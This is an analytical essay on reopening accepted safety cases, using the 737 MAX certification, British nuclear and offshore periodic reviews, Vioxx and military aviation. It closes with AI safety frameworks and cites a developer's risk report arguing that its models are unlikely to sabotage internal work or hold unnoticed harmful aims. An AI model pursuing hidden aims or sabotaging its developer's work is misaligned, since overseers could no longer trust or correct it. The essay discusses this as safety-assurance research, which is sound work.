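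## How much contrary evidence should be enough: the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019, killing 346 people. Between the crashes, the FAA, which had approved the design, estimated the risk of another crash and let the fleet keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software at fault. Because FAA engineers quantified their reading of the evidence, it is possible to ask whether that evidence was too weak to act on or whether people discounted it.

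Boeing added the software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), because the MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled. When the nose pointed too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down. It read this angle, called the angle of attack, from only one of the aircraft's two sensors. If that sensor read falsely high, MCAS pushed the nose down when nothing was wrong, and could do so repeatedly. Most of the internal documents became public through the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

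### The alert that Boeing left broken

The approved design included a cockpit alert that appeared when the two sensors differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. In July 2015 Boeing's supplier, Collins, changed the software to fix a different fault. After the change, the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional dial, which fewer than 20% of the MAXs had. Boeing tested the new software and accepted it without noticing the problem.

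Boeing found the mistake in August 2017, three months after the MAX began carrying passengers. Its reviewers judged that the missing alert did not make the aircraft less safe and put off the repair until a software update planned for 2020 with a new version, the MAX 10. An "authorized representative", a Boeing employee who acts for the FAA, agreed. In October a Boeing employee argued that pilots needed a bulletin about "what they may be missing". Boeing drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it, and a year later it gave Lion Air a manual that described the alert as working. When Lion Air flight 610 crashed, about 200 aircraft were flying without the alert, and Boeing had not told the FAA that it was missing.

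Boeing knew that the alert was broken but doubted that this mattered, because pilots fly by airspeed and altitude and the alert did not call for any particular action. The FAA also said later that the alert was not critical to safety. This would be a good argument for an aircraft on which a bad sensor can only mislead the pilots, but on the MAX a bad sensor could also cause MCAS to move the tail. To see the connection, the reviewers would have had to know that MCAS relied on one sensor. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer who approved MCAS, told the committee that he had not known this. A living safety case that listed every claim depending on the sensor would have shown the broken alert and MCAS's reliance on one sensor together.

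Boeing's reviewers also took too narrow a view by asking only whether the missing alert was dangerous. Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told the committee in 2019 that safety rules did not require the alert, but that once it was part of the approved design it had to work on every aircraft. Its absence therefore departed from what the FAA had accepted, whether or not it was dangerous. If Boeing had reported that departure, someone outside the company could have asked what else depended on the sensors.

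Boeing sent Collins new requirements 16 days after Lion Air flight 610 crashed, so technical difficulty does not explain the three-year wait. The committee counts the alert as one of three missed chances to discover the faulty sensor before that flight took off. The repair shop that miscalibrated the sensor and the airline that installed it had the other two.

### From the first crash to the grounding

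The FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive, a binding order to operators, only nine days after the Lion Air crash, but it took much longer to take any further action.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 October 2018 | Lion Air flight 610 crashes into the Java Sea, killing 189 people |
| 6–7 November | Boeing, then the FAA, tells pilots what to do if a faulty sensor moves the stabiliser |
| 10 November | Boeing describes MCAS to airlines, most of which had never heard of it |
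| 27 November | Boeing tells American Airlines pilots that the software fix may take about six weeks |
| 3 December | FAA engineers estimate the risk of further crashes |
| 11 December | A review board in the FAA's Seattle certification office considers the estimate |
| 17 December | Boeing tells the FAA that its certification work on MCAS broke no rules |
| 14 February 2019 | The FAA's head of safety describes the crash to two members of Congress as a "one-off" |
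| 10 March | Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashes, killing 157 people |
| 13 March | The FAA grounds the 737 MAX |

The November directive was an interim measure. It told pilots to follow the existing checklist for a runaway stabiliser if the tail moved on its own and they saw any of nine listed signs. It did not mention MCAS because an FAA manager had removed the name from the draft. The agency later explained that an unfamiliar name could confuse pilots in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that this left pilots without a proper understanding of the system. She added that the signs of an MCAS failure differed from those of an ordinary runaway stabiliser, which would make the failure slower to diagnose.

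China, the European Union, Canada and others grounded the aircraft before the United States did (House Transportation Committee, preliminary findings, 2020). None of them had issued the original certificate, so the sequence fits Staw's finding that people are slower to abandon decisions they made themselves. But these governments also had less to lose, since Boeing is an American company. According to AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max*, the FAA was waiting for more detailed data and did not overrule its own staff.

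### The estimate of 15 crashes

The FAA's engineers made their December estimate with the agency's standard method, the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). Broadly, an engineer multiplies together estimates of how often a fault will occur, how likely it is to end in a crash, and how much the fleet will fly.

For the MAX, the engineers assumed that one crew in 100 would fail to respond properly when a false reading set off MCAS. They also assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft over 30 years. On those assumptions, and with the November directive in force, they expected more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths if Boeing never repaired the software.

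The committee's staff pointed out that this is one fatal crash every two years. That is the average over 30 years with the software unchanged, but the FAA expected a fix by July 2019, so the board had to decide whether the fleet could keep flying for about seven more months.

A simplified calculation, not the FAA's own, suggests why seven months could look tolerable. The fleet would fly 4,800 aircraft × 30 years = 144,000 aircraft-years, so 15 crashes would be about 0.0001 per aircraft-year. The 387 MAXs that existed by March 2019 would fly about 226 aircraft-years in seven months, giving about 0.02 expected crashes. If one crew in 10 failed instead of one in 100, the crash figures would all be ten times higher.

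| | One crew in 100 fails | One crew in 10 fails |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per aircraft-year | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Expected crashes in seven months | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Chance of at least one crash | 2% | 21% |
| Expected deaths, at 193 per crash | 4.5 | 45 |

In the left-hand column, the fleet of 387 would have one crash every 25 years, and a manager might reasonably let it fly until July. In the right-hand column, there would be a one in five chance of another crash before the repair arrived. The fleet size and the length of the wait were fairly well known, so the decision depended mostly on how many crews would fail.

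### Where one in 100 came from

Nobody had measured how often airline crews failed to cope with a false MCAS activation. The FAA generally fills such gaps mainly with engineering judgement, according to the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), a review by outside experts. The National Academies also found that the methodology, known as TARAM, has no way to properly assess how reliable crews are.

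In late 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator, and Boeing recorded that such a slow reaction would be "catastrophic". The typical reaction took about four seconds, which is also the time FAA guidance allows for recognising and reacting to a runaway stabiliser. Boeing repeated the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but has found no record of sharing it with the FAA. One slow pilot does not prove that one in 10 would fail, but he was a professional test pilot, and airline crews would face the fault unprepared, with other alarms sounding.

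The Lion Air crash was also evidence about the crew failure rate. If the fleet grew steadily to about 250 aircraft between May 2017 and the crash, it had flown roughly 177 aircraft-years. At the FAA's rate, the chance of a crash in that time was about 2%. If one crew in 10 fails, the chance was about 17%, roughly nine times as high.

Suppose an engineer had initially put 90% probability on one in 100 and 10% on one in 10. By the reasoning used for the chemical plant, the Lion Air crash should have moved him to about even odds between the two. He would then have expected about 0.13 crashes in the next seven months, roughly midway between the two columns.

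The FAA could fairly answer that the Lion Air pilots flew before the directive and had never heard of MCAS, whereas its estimate of one in 100 was for pilots who had read the warning. But if the true failure rate was one in 10 before the directive, the warning would have had to make crews ten times more reliable to justify that estimate. Endsley's criticisms are a reason to doubt that it did, and the FAA had no measurements to counter them.

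The FAA could have tested the assumption with a small simulator study. Suppose 30 ordinary crews who had read the directive had each faced a false activation. If the true failure rate was one crew in 10, there was a 96% chance that at least one of the 30 would have failed. Thirty successes would have been good evidence against a rate that high, but not enough to show that the rate was as low as one in 100, which would take about 300 crews without a failure. Boeing and the FAA did schedule simulator sessions, to decide what training pilots would need for the redesigned MCAS, for 13 March 2019, the day the FAA grounded the fleet.

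The second crash was much stronger evidence against the estimate. Between the directive and the Ethiopian Airlines crash, the fleet flew about 106 aircraft-years. If one crew in 100 failed, the chance of another such crash in that time was about 1%. On 10 March the FAA did not yet know whether the cause was the same. It had reason to seek more data, but that uncertainty was a poor reason to let the aircraft keep flying in the meantime. The three-day wait to ground the fleet probably mattered much less than the four months before it. Even if half of all crews would have failed, three more days of flying by 387 aircraft added about 0.02 expected crashes.

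### How the FAA's limits treat uncertainty

The FAA's Seattle office makes two decisions about a suspected fault. According to the National Academies, the review board first decides whether the condition is unsafe. It can do this without any calculation if a foreseeable single failure could cause a catastrophe. A false reading from one sensor on the MAX clearly meets this standard.

The board then decides how urgent the repair is. The National Academies found that the written procedure for this decision relies only on two numbers from TARAM. The first is the risk to the fleet over the next 90 days. For 387 MAXs, the simplified rates give 0.01 expected crashes if one crew in 100 fails and 0.1 if one in 10 does. The second is the "outer marker" time, or how long the fleet can fly without a repair before its accumulated risk reaches the FAA's guideline.

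Suppose the guideline were 0.1 expected crashes, a figure invented for illustration. If one crew in 100 failed to recover from the fault, the MAX fleet would take about 30 months to reach the guideline, so a repair in July would be soon enough. If one in 10 failed, the fleet would reach it in about three months, and the FAA would have to restrict or ground the aircraft long before July. The single-sensor design is enough for the FAA to judge the fault unsafe, but the written procedure has no way to count that design when the FAA decides how soon the repair must be made.

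The FAA also compares only the central estimate with its guideline. Engineers sometimes vary one input at a time, but they do not calculate the combined effect of all the uncertainties. The National Academies recommend calculating a range. If the whole range lies below the guideline, the FAA can accept the risk, and if it all lies above, the FAA cannot. If the guideline falls inside the range, officials should collect more data or give more weight to other protections, such as backups and safety margins. With the invented guideline of 0.1, the MAX range of 0.02 to 0.24 falls in this last group, whereas a single figure of 0.02 would have passed.

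The National Academies found no documented independent review of the results either. A second team might well have asked where the one in 100 figure came from. The nuclear industry and NASA already have methods for estimating human error. These methods split a task into steps, give each step a basic error rate, often from simulator data, and adjust it for things like stress and training. Some work poorly for fast-moving emergencies, but even a rough attempt would have drawn attention to the missing data.

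### The FAA's defence and the committee's reply

Stephen Dickson, who became head of the FAA after the crashes, defended the decision at a hearing in December 2019. He said that the agency relied on data, that no number of accidents was acceptable, and that the FAA had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash. The committee replied by citing his later written answers, which said that the FAA had known after the accident that a faulty sensor had led MCAS to push the nose down. By the time it issued the directive, the FAA had also decided that MCAS needed a redesign. The committee is right, because the FAA could tell which software to repair without waiting the year that investigators took to finish their report.

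Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, made a better argument when he told the committee's staff that pilots are part of an aircraft's design, that the directive was an interim measure and that work on the permanent repair had started at once. Every airliner has faults that crews must handle, and an agency that grounded a fleet for each of them would stop most flying. But his argument works only if crews can handle this fault, and the Lion Air crash had put that in doubt.

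According to HSToday, the Transportation Department's inspector general later concluded that the FAA's actions after the accidents followed its risk procedures. This finding clears individual officials of breaking the rules. It also suggests that other officials following the same procedures could have made the same decision.

The committee could not establish which senior officials had seen the estimate of 15 crashes, because the FAA refused to say. Bahrami knew that the agency used TARAM but said he was not familiar with the details of this analysis. As with TEPCO's civil engineers, the people who had worked out the danger may have had little contact with the people who could have acted on it.

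### What the four views explain

Biased reading explains well how officials interpreted the first crash. The FAA had approved MCAS on the assumption that pilots would quickly recognise and stop a false activation. The crash undercut that assumption, yet officials still relied on it to explain what had happened, reasoning that competent pilots should have coped. Bahrami said that learning about the single sensor, the missing risk assessment and the broken alert had raised no serious red flags for him, because the cockpit design relied on pilots to intervene. In 2020, Teal treated the MAX's acceptance as proof of its safety, saying that "by defining and delivering and certifying the aircraft, it has been determined as safe". He was speaking after the accidents, when he had reason to defend his work, so this is weak evidence of what he believed earlier.

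This view fits the FAA's engineers less well, because they wrote down an estimate of more than 15 crashes, which people intent on protecting an approval would be unlikely to do.

Money explains more of Boeing's behaviour than the FAA's, since the FAA sold no planes, though it did have its own approval to defend. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAXs between the two crashes. Captain Dan Carey, then president of the American Airlines pilots' union, testified that Boeing had designed the MAX to feel like the older 737 so that airlines would spend less on training. In January 2019, while redesigning MCAS to make it safer, Boeing proposed that pilots be trained on it only through reading. The company wrote that the differences between the MAX and the older 737 did not affect flight safety.

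Legal finality was only a small obstacle to reopening the 737 MAX's safety case. The FAA can order changes to an unsafe design without passing anything like the nuclear backfit test, and it issued the directive within days. Still, a single crash can mislead, as supporters of finality argue. The sensor on the Lion Air plane was miscalibrated, and both the repair shop and the airline had missed it, so in November it was reasonable to ask whether maintenance was the main cause.

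The most striking evidence supports those who blame badly kept safety cases. In March 2016 Boeing redesigned MCAS to work at lower speeds and gave it more power over the tail. Boeing had already finished analysing the effects of single and multiple failures and did not repeat the analysis. The hazard table still described the earlier version. Boeing told the FAA all this on 17 December 2018 and said that it had broken no rules.

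The FAA was also not well placed to notice the gap before the Lion Air crash. It had handed final approval of MCAS back to Boeing, and its certification engineers reviewed the system in detail only after the crash, according to Insurance Journal's (2020) summary of the inspector general's timeline. In early January 2019 the engineers started asking Boeing detailed questions. They concluded that an independent reviewer could not have understood from Boeing's safety assessment how MCAS worked or how it might affect other systems, The Columbian reports. FAA managers were still reviewing that conclusion when the Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed.

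By mid-December, the FAA knew that a single sensor could set off MCAS, that one crew had failed to cope when this happened, and that the accepted analysis described a different version of the system. The FAA would almost certainly have refused a new design with those three problems, so the certificate meets the test for lock-in. The evidence was strong enough to reopen the case, even if it did not prove that there would be another crash in the next seven months.

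The FAA could have reopened the safety case without grounding the fleet. It could have named MCAS in the directive, required every crew to practise a false activation in a simulator, and required each aircraft to have a working disagree alert before it flew. It could also have stopped deliveries, which would have left the fleet nearly two-fifths smaller than it was by March. The committee's strongest criticism is that the FAA continued to rely on a warning it had not tested while the number of aircraft at risk grew.

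### What has changed since

The biggest changes were to the MAX itself. Boeing redesigned the software to use both flight control computers at once, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2022). The FAA checked the design changes itself instead of delegating the work to Boeing, and recertified the aircraft on 18 November 2020. A month later Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which the Senate Commerce Committee described as a correction to safety oversight.

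The FAA has been slower to reform its risk method. In 2022 the National Academies gave it 18 months to write rules for handling uncertainty and 12 months to study independent review. The inspector general later found that the FAA had gone more than a decade without updating its main guidance on assessing risk after an accident, and that it still lacked measurements of how pilots react to unusual situations. The FAA accepted all seven of the inspector general's recommendations, which include documenting how it decides whether to ground a fleet, revising the TARAM handbook and formally training the engineers who use it. If the FAA only updates the data in the handbook and goes on comparing single estimates with a guideline, another guess like one in 100 could go unnoticed.

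Better data on pilots will also help only if the tests that produce it are independent. During recertification, the FAA ran simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, which were supposed to supply the kind of evidence missing in December 2018. Senate Commerce Committee staff found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced those tests.

The FAA acted much faster in 2024. On 5 January a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a 737-9 MAX in flight. The next day the agency grounded 171 of these aircraft, according to the FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft*. This decision was also easier, so the speed alone doesn't show that the FAA had learned a lesson. The missing panel left little doubt about what had failed, inspectors could check the same part on other aircraft, and the FAA did not have to predict how pilots would respond.

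A more recent engine problem is closer to the situation in December 2018. In June 2025, after a bird strike at New Orleans, the National Transportation Safety Board warned that a device in the MAX's engines could damage the oil system and send smoke into the cockpit or cabin. It was concerned that crews were not fully aware of the hazard and asked the FAA to make sure airlines told them. Boeing and the engine maker, CFM, say they are addressing the recommendations, but AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue* reports that a government watchdog has since pressed the FAA to act. As in 2018, the risk while the fleet waits for a repair depends partly on how crews respond to an emergency that few of them have practised.

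## Whether scheduled reviews and independent bodies get cases reopened

In December 2018 the FAA had good reason to reopen the 737 MAX certificate, but it had no deadline for deciding, and it was judging a certificate it had granted itself. One obvious remedy is a rule that reopens every safety case on a fixed date, as in British nuclear and offshore law. The other is to let someone who did not accept the case decide whether to reopen it. The American government tried a version of the second remedy after heart attacks were linked to the painkiller rofecoxib (sold as Vioxx), and the British government did so after the loss of the Nimrod.

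A fixed review date should help most where people fear admitting an error. If a ferry manager re-examines the passenger limit because of a deckhand's report, it suggests that somebody got the limit wrong. A scheduled ten-year review avoids that suggestion.

### The ten-yearly nuclear review

Licence condition 15 requires every British nuclear operator to review its safety cases periodically. The condition sets no interval, but ONR expects a full review about every ten years and smaller ones every one to three years, according to its *Periodic Safety Review (PSR)* (2022). The operator does the work, led by the safety case's owner, typically the plant's manager. ONR normally has a year to assess the result before a "decision date".

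ONR's *LC 15* requires the operator to check that the safety case still describes the real plant and to compare the case with current standards for new plants. The operator must also look for ageing, take account of incidents and new research, and explain why any recommendation from an earlier review is still outstanding. Finally, it must judge whether the plant can run safely for another ten years.

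Under the British review, if a plant falls short of a modern standard, the operator should close the gap by the decision date, or normally within two years after it. Otherwise the operator has to show that closing the gap is impossible, would come too late to matter before a guaranteed shutdown, or would cost grossly more than the benefit. Under the American backfit rule, the NRC usually has to show that a change is worth its cost. The British review therefore puts much of the burden of proof back on the operator.

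If a review is inadequate, ONR can direct the operator to do another one, demand specific improvements or order a shutdown. Inspectors rarely use the formal powers in condition 15 and mostly work through the operator's own procedures.

### The Magnox reactors

The best evidence that such reviews can force changes comes from the Magnox stations, Britain's first generation of nuclear power plants. Their owners had planned to run them for 20 to 25 years, and in the late 1970s asked to run them for longer. The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate (NII), ONR's predecessor, agreed on condition that the owners completed a "long term safety review" of each station. Ten-yearly reviews followed in the 1990s.

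When the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate assessed the first two long-term safety reviews of Magnox nuclear power stations, at Berkeley and Bradwell, it identified 12 problems that probably affected most of the other stations (*Report by HM NII on the results of Magnox LTSRs and PSRs*). In 1988 the owners agreed to tackle these at every station without waiting for each review to finish. They added independent ways to shut the reactors down and cool them, and built emergency centres for use if an accident made a control room uninhabitable. The programme cost about £100 million.

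Three stations closed instead of completing the work. At Berkeley, NII wanted a satisfactory plan for modifications and difficult inspections by March 1989, and the owner shut the station that month. Hunterston A could not run past March 1990 unless its owner settled every key requirement, and the owner closed it by then. At Trawsfynydd, the steel reactor vessels had received more than twice the neutron dose of any other steel Magnox vessel, which made them more brittle. The reactors had been off since February 1991 while the owner tried to produce a better safety case for the vessels, but it gave up in July 1993.

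The owners gave economic reasons for all three closures. These were probably genuine, but the cost of satisfying NII was one of the economic factors. Operators usually have a financial reason not to reopen a safety case. But here permission was going to run out, so an owner who did nothing would lose the station.

NII called the work on the 12 problems "a major success story". It was describing its own programme, but the modifications and closures are hard to dispute. NII also acknowledged that all the work following the ten-yearly reviews took longer than planned, partly because it and the owners had too few specialists. One of the 12 problems, earthquakes, was still unresolved in 2000. The reactors ran in the meantime, which NII considered safe because inspectors examined each one every two or three years.

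### An inadequate review at Sizewell B

In January 2024 EDF submitted its third ten-yearly review of Sizewell B, Britain's only working pressurised water reactor. EDF listed 42 significant improvements and 295 minor ones, found nothing it had to fix immediately, and concluded that the plant was safe to run until 2035. EDF's internal assurance team had checked the review, and its nuclear safety committee supported it.

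ONR's *Assessment of the Third Periodic Safety Review (PSR3)* (2025) was less favourable. Twelve of ONR's 15 assessments found the review adequate. The other three, on plant faults and internal and external hazards, found it inadequate because EDF had not examined these subjects in enough depth and had left out part of the fault analysis. ONR had already criticised some of these failings at EDF's other stations. EDF had also not finished some significant improvements from the previous review, whose decision date was January 2015, so they were about eight years past ONR's normal limit.

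ONR sent EDF an enforcement letter and told it to redo the inadequate parts. ONR said it could not judge whether the plant was suitable for the period from 2025 to 2035 until EDF had done so. It let the reactor run because inspectors had found no immediate safety concern. In August 2026, ONR's *Consent to Start up the Sizewell B Reactor* found no outstanding issue that prevented a restart after a periodic shutdown, and recommended one.

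Rae and Alexander judge a check by whether it could reveal a problem if there were one. EDF's internal checks missed the gaps and ONR's inspectors found them, so an outside assessor can stop a review from becoming routine confirmation. But the main consequence of an inadequate review was another review. EDF kept its permission to operate, which the Magnox owners would have lost. ONR may well have been right to allow this, since a poor review doesn't mean that the plant has a fault. But its decision shows that a plant can keep operating past the ten-year date without an adequate review.

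Some reviews confirm the existing safety case. ONR's *Assessment of the Heysham 2 and Torness third periodic safety review (PSR3)* (2020) accepted EDF's case for running those two stations until 2030. ONR still raised seven matters that EDF had not dealt with adequately, which suggests that its inspectors were looking for problems. EDF had also completed every action from the previous review. At these stations EDF reviewed individual safety cases on a rolling programme, whereas at Sizewell B it relied on one large review every ten years. The comparison covers only three stations, but it is consistent with the argument for living safety cases.

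Routine inspections can also find new evidence between ten-yearly reviews. When NII accepted an earlier review of Hunterston B, it said that an adequate review was necessary for ten more years of operation but "in no way sufficient", according to World Nuclear News' *Safety reviews complete for Hunterston B and Hinkley Point B*. In 2018 a routine inspection at the station found more cracks in one reactor's graphite core than EDF had predicted, and the reactor stayed shut down until 2020.

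### The five-yearly offshore review

Offshore operators must review their safety cases at least every five years, but the regulator does much less with the result. *The Offshore Thorough Review Process And Summaries Inspection Guide* (Offshore Major Accident Regulator, 2019) tells inspectors to expect the operator to re-examine the case's basic assumptions, look for changes and ageing, compare the platform with newer standards, and consult the workforce. The operator sends the regulator a summary within 28 days of finishing.

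The regulator acknowledges the summary of the review and may use it to plan inspections, but it does not assess or accept the review. It can also direct the operator to carry out an extra review. The operator "might consider" using reviewers who do not maintain the safety case, but it does not have to.

The guide also tells operators to keep recent inspection concerns out of the review, in case they distort its aims, and to deal with them separately. This should stop one topical problem from dominating the review, but the people who check the assumptions may then not consider the latest evidence against those assumptions.

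A superficial review could easily go unnoticed under this system. There is no good count of how often that happens, but a related check gives some cause for concern. Offshore operators must also hire independent verifiers to check safety-critical equipment. In 2025 HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, reported that verifiers often confirmed only that the operator had done its own checks, not that the equipment was in good condition. HSE also reported that some operators had failed to tell the verifiers about critical anomalies.

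### Vioxx, from the first signal to withdrawal

The FDA, the US medicines regulator, approved rofecoxib on 20 May 1999 for arthritis and pain. Merck had designed the drug to avoid the stomach damage that older painkillers can cause. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* describes VIGOR, the trial Merck ran to test this in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. One group took 50 mg of rofecoxib once a day, and the other took 500 mg of naproxen, an older drug, twice a day. The drugs worked about equally well against arthritis, but rofecoxib roughly halved serious damage to the stomach and gut.

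In a trial comparing rofecoxib with naproxen, about 20 people (0.5%) in the rofecoxib group had heart attacks, compared with four (0.1%) in the naproxen group, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* Merck submitted the trial to the FDA in June 2000.

VIGOR had no placebo group, so the difference could mean that rofecoxib caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them, as aspirin does. The trial's investigators suggested that naproxen was protective. This was worth considering, but if rofecoxib had no effect on the heart, naproxen must have prevented 80% of heart attacks, whereas aspirin prevents perhaps a third. If naproxen were as protective as aspirin, a group taking neither drug would have had about six heart attacks, still far fewer than the 20 in the rofecoxib group. Because the naproxen group had only four, chance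 could account for part of the remaining gap, but the explanation required a good deal of luck as well as an unusually strong protective effect from naproxen.

In February 2001 the FDA prepared two reports on possible heart problems. According to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*, scientists urged the agency to ask for more safety trials, but it only required Merck to add precautions to the label. The warning about heart attacks and strokes appeared in April 2002, 22 months after the FDA received the VIGOR results.

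Merck got clearer evidence from APPROVe, a trial of whether rofecoxib could prevent growths in the bowel. Unlike VIGOR, this trial had a placebo group, and after 18 months the patients on rofecoxib were having more heart attacks and strokes than those on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, four years and three months after submitting VIGOR. About two million Americans were taking it at the time, according to *Responding Rapidly to FDA Drug Withdrawals*.

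Estimates of the harm from rofecoxib vary with the assumptions. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* applies the APPROVe trial's rate of 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients to more than 80 million users, which gives a potential 1.3 million. This is probably much too high, because many people took the drug for far less time than the trial patients did, but even a tenth of it would be 130,000.

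The FDA might still have approved rofecoxib in 1999 if it had already seen the VIGOR results, because the drug reduced bleeding ulcers, which also kill people. But it would probably have required a warning about the heart risk from the start, and perhaps a trial designed to measure that risk. The drug stayed on sale without that warning for 22 months after the FDA received VIGOR, and Merck withdrew it before anyone had completed such a trial. This comes close to lock-in of the approval's original terms, though perhaps not of the approval itself.

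### The office that approved and the office that monitored

When rofecoxib was on sale, the FDA's Office of New Drugs both approved drugs and decided what to do about problems that emerged later. A smaller safety office analysed reports of harm but could only advise. In November 2004 one of its scientists, David Graham, told a Senate committee that the division that had approved a drug was typically the greatest obstacle to dealing with its dangers. Graham was a party to the dispute, but Staw found a similar pattern in banks, which wrote off more bad loans after senior managers had left.

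The Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, reported on the system in September 2006. According to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, the institute blamed the system's problems on limited resources, a poor organisational culture in the FDA's drugs centre, and a lack of regulatory authority and leadership. It also found that the safety office had too little power compared with the Office of New Drugs. It recommended that the two offices share authority over safety decisions after approval, and that each new drug have a scheduled review five years after approval.

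In September 2007, Congress passed the FDA Amendments Act, which let the FDA order label changes and safety trials for drugs already on sale. Previously, the agency had to negotiate label wording with the company and could seldom compel a trial. The Act also let it require a plan to control a drug's risks, for example by restricting who could prescribe it. Officials had to consult both offices about a risk plan, but the Act did not give the safety office the joint authority that the institute had recommended.

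For a danger like rofecoxib's, the power to order a trial probably matters more than which office is in charge. By one estimate, doctors and patients fail to report over 90% of serious drug reactions. Heart attacks are also common in older people with arthritis, so a doctor who sees one has little reason to suspect a painkiller. A separate safety office that relied on those reports would have had trouble proving its case, however independent it was. The FDA could have ordered a heart trial in 2000 if it had already had the powers it gained in 2007 and the officials in charge had wanted one.

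Outside experts can be more lenient than the regulator. *Getting It Right* reports that after rofecoxib was withdrawn, an FDA advisory committee recommended keeping two similar drugs, Celebrex and Bextra, on sale with severe warnings and no advertising to consumers. But the FDA asked Pfizer to withdraw Bextra, partly because it could also cause dangerous skin reactions. Ten of the committee's 32 members had ties to companies that made such drugs, and nine of those ten had voted to keep Bextra on sale.

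The evidence on whether regulators now act faster is limited. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) studied 462 medicines that companies or regulators withdrew somewhere in the world between 1953 and 2013 because of harmful effects. The median delay between the first report of harm and the first withdrawal was six years, and it did not consistently shorten over time. This counts against the idea that experience alone speeds up withdrawals, but it is weak evidence about the American reforms because the study covers many countries and only a few years after 2007. The study also leaves out drugs that regulators dealt with quickly by adding a warning.

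### The Military Aviation Authority

Before the Nimrod accident, the leader of an RAF project team was responsible for both an aircraft's budget and its airworthiness. Haddon-Cave recommended separating the two, and in 2010 the Ministry of Defence set up the Military Aviation Authority. It writes the safety rules for military flying, audits the organisations that fly and maintain aircraft, and oversees design certification. Under its rules, named senior officers called duty holders are personally responsible for the risk to life from the aircraft they operate. The authority is independent of the units that fly and buy aircraft, but it is still part of the ministry that pays for them.

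There is little public evidence about how often the authority has reopened an accepted safety case. In one encouraging example, the RAF stopped flying its air cadet gliders in April 2014 because of doubts about their airworthiness. It did so without waiting for a fatal accident, and many of the gliders never flew with cadets again. The RAF acted on an undercutting defeater, which people failed to do with the Nimrod. But it is unclear how much credit the authority deserves, and grounding training gliders is much easier than grounding a reconnaissance aircraft that troops in Afghanistan rely on. A fall in fatal accidents would not prove that the authority is effective either, because the RAF has also retired old aircraft and flown fewer combat missions.

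A regulator's independence can also change after it is set up. The UK government plans to give ONR a legal objective to further the government's growth, climate and national security goals, and to merge it with the defence nuclear regulator. The government promises to keep safety standards in line with international norms, but the objective could still give officials a reason to count lost electricity against reopening a case. Japan's NISA had a stronger conflict of this kind because it belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

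### Cases that people were right to leave closed

Nearly all these examples are well known because something went wrong. Few people study warnings that a regulator examined and rightly dismissed, so the published cases make regulators who leave approvals alone look worse than they are.

Suppose that two agencies each receive 200 alarms about approved drugs, and that later trials show 20 of the drugs to be dangerous and 180 to be safe. One agency restricts 18 of the dangerous drugs and 90 of the safe ones. The other restricts 12 of the dangerous drugs and nine of the safe ones. The first agency leaves two dangerous drugs unrestricted and the second leaves eight, but the first also restricts 81 more safe drugs. Which agency did better depends on how much harm the dangerous drugs did and how badly patients needed the safe ones. An investigator who looks only at disasters will miss the restricted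 safe drugs and recommend copying the first agency.

A fair study would therefore start with the lists of possible safety problems that the FDA has published regularly since the 2007 Act. Researchers could follow every drug on those lists, record how long the FDA took to impose an interim measure, and check later whether the evidence supported that measure. To measure the effect of a separate safety body, they could compare how the FDA and the European Medicines Agency, which has had a separate safety committee since 2012, handled the same possible problem with the same drug.

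ONR or an operator could test scheduled reviews more directly by putting known errors into copies of a real safety case. These might include a leak rate as wrong as the Nimrod's and an assumption that is no longer true of the plant. ONR or the operator would then compare how many errors were found by reviewers from the team that maintains the case and by reviewers from outside. If the outsiders found many more, that would justify making independent reviewers compulsory offshore. Finding out whether managers act on what reviewers tell them would require a different test.

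## What AI laws and company policies say about reopening a safety argument

Few AI developers publish a full safety case, and most spread the argument over several documents. A system card, published with a new model, gives safety test results. A risk report explains why a company thinks its models as a group are safe enough to keep using. In Europe, a provider also writes a Model Report to explain to the EU AI Office why a model's systemic risks are acceptable. Companies judge all of these against a safety framework, a policy stating which dangers they test for and what safeguards each level of danger requires. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), at least 12 companies had a framework by late 2025.

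Some of these documents come close to a safety case. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argues in eight numbered claims that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by sabotaging work inside the company. One claim, based partly on Anthropic's experience with earlier models, is that a model is very unlikely to have severe harmful aims that nobody has noticed. If researchers found such aims in one of those earlier models, readers could see which claim about the new models had lost support.

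### When a European provider has to update its argument

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, or loss of human control over a model. Providers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code. The European Commission's page for the code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

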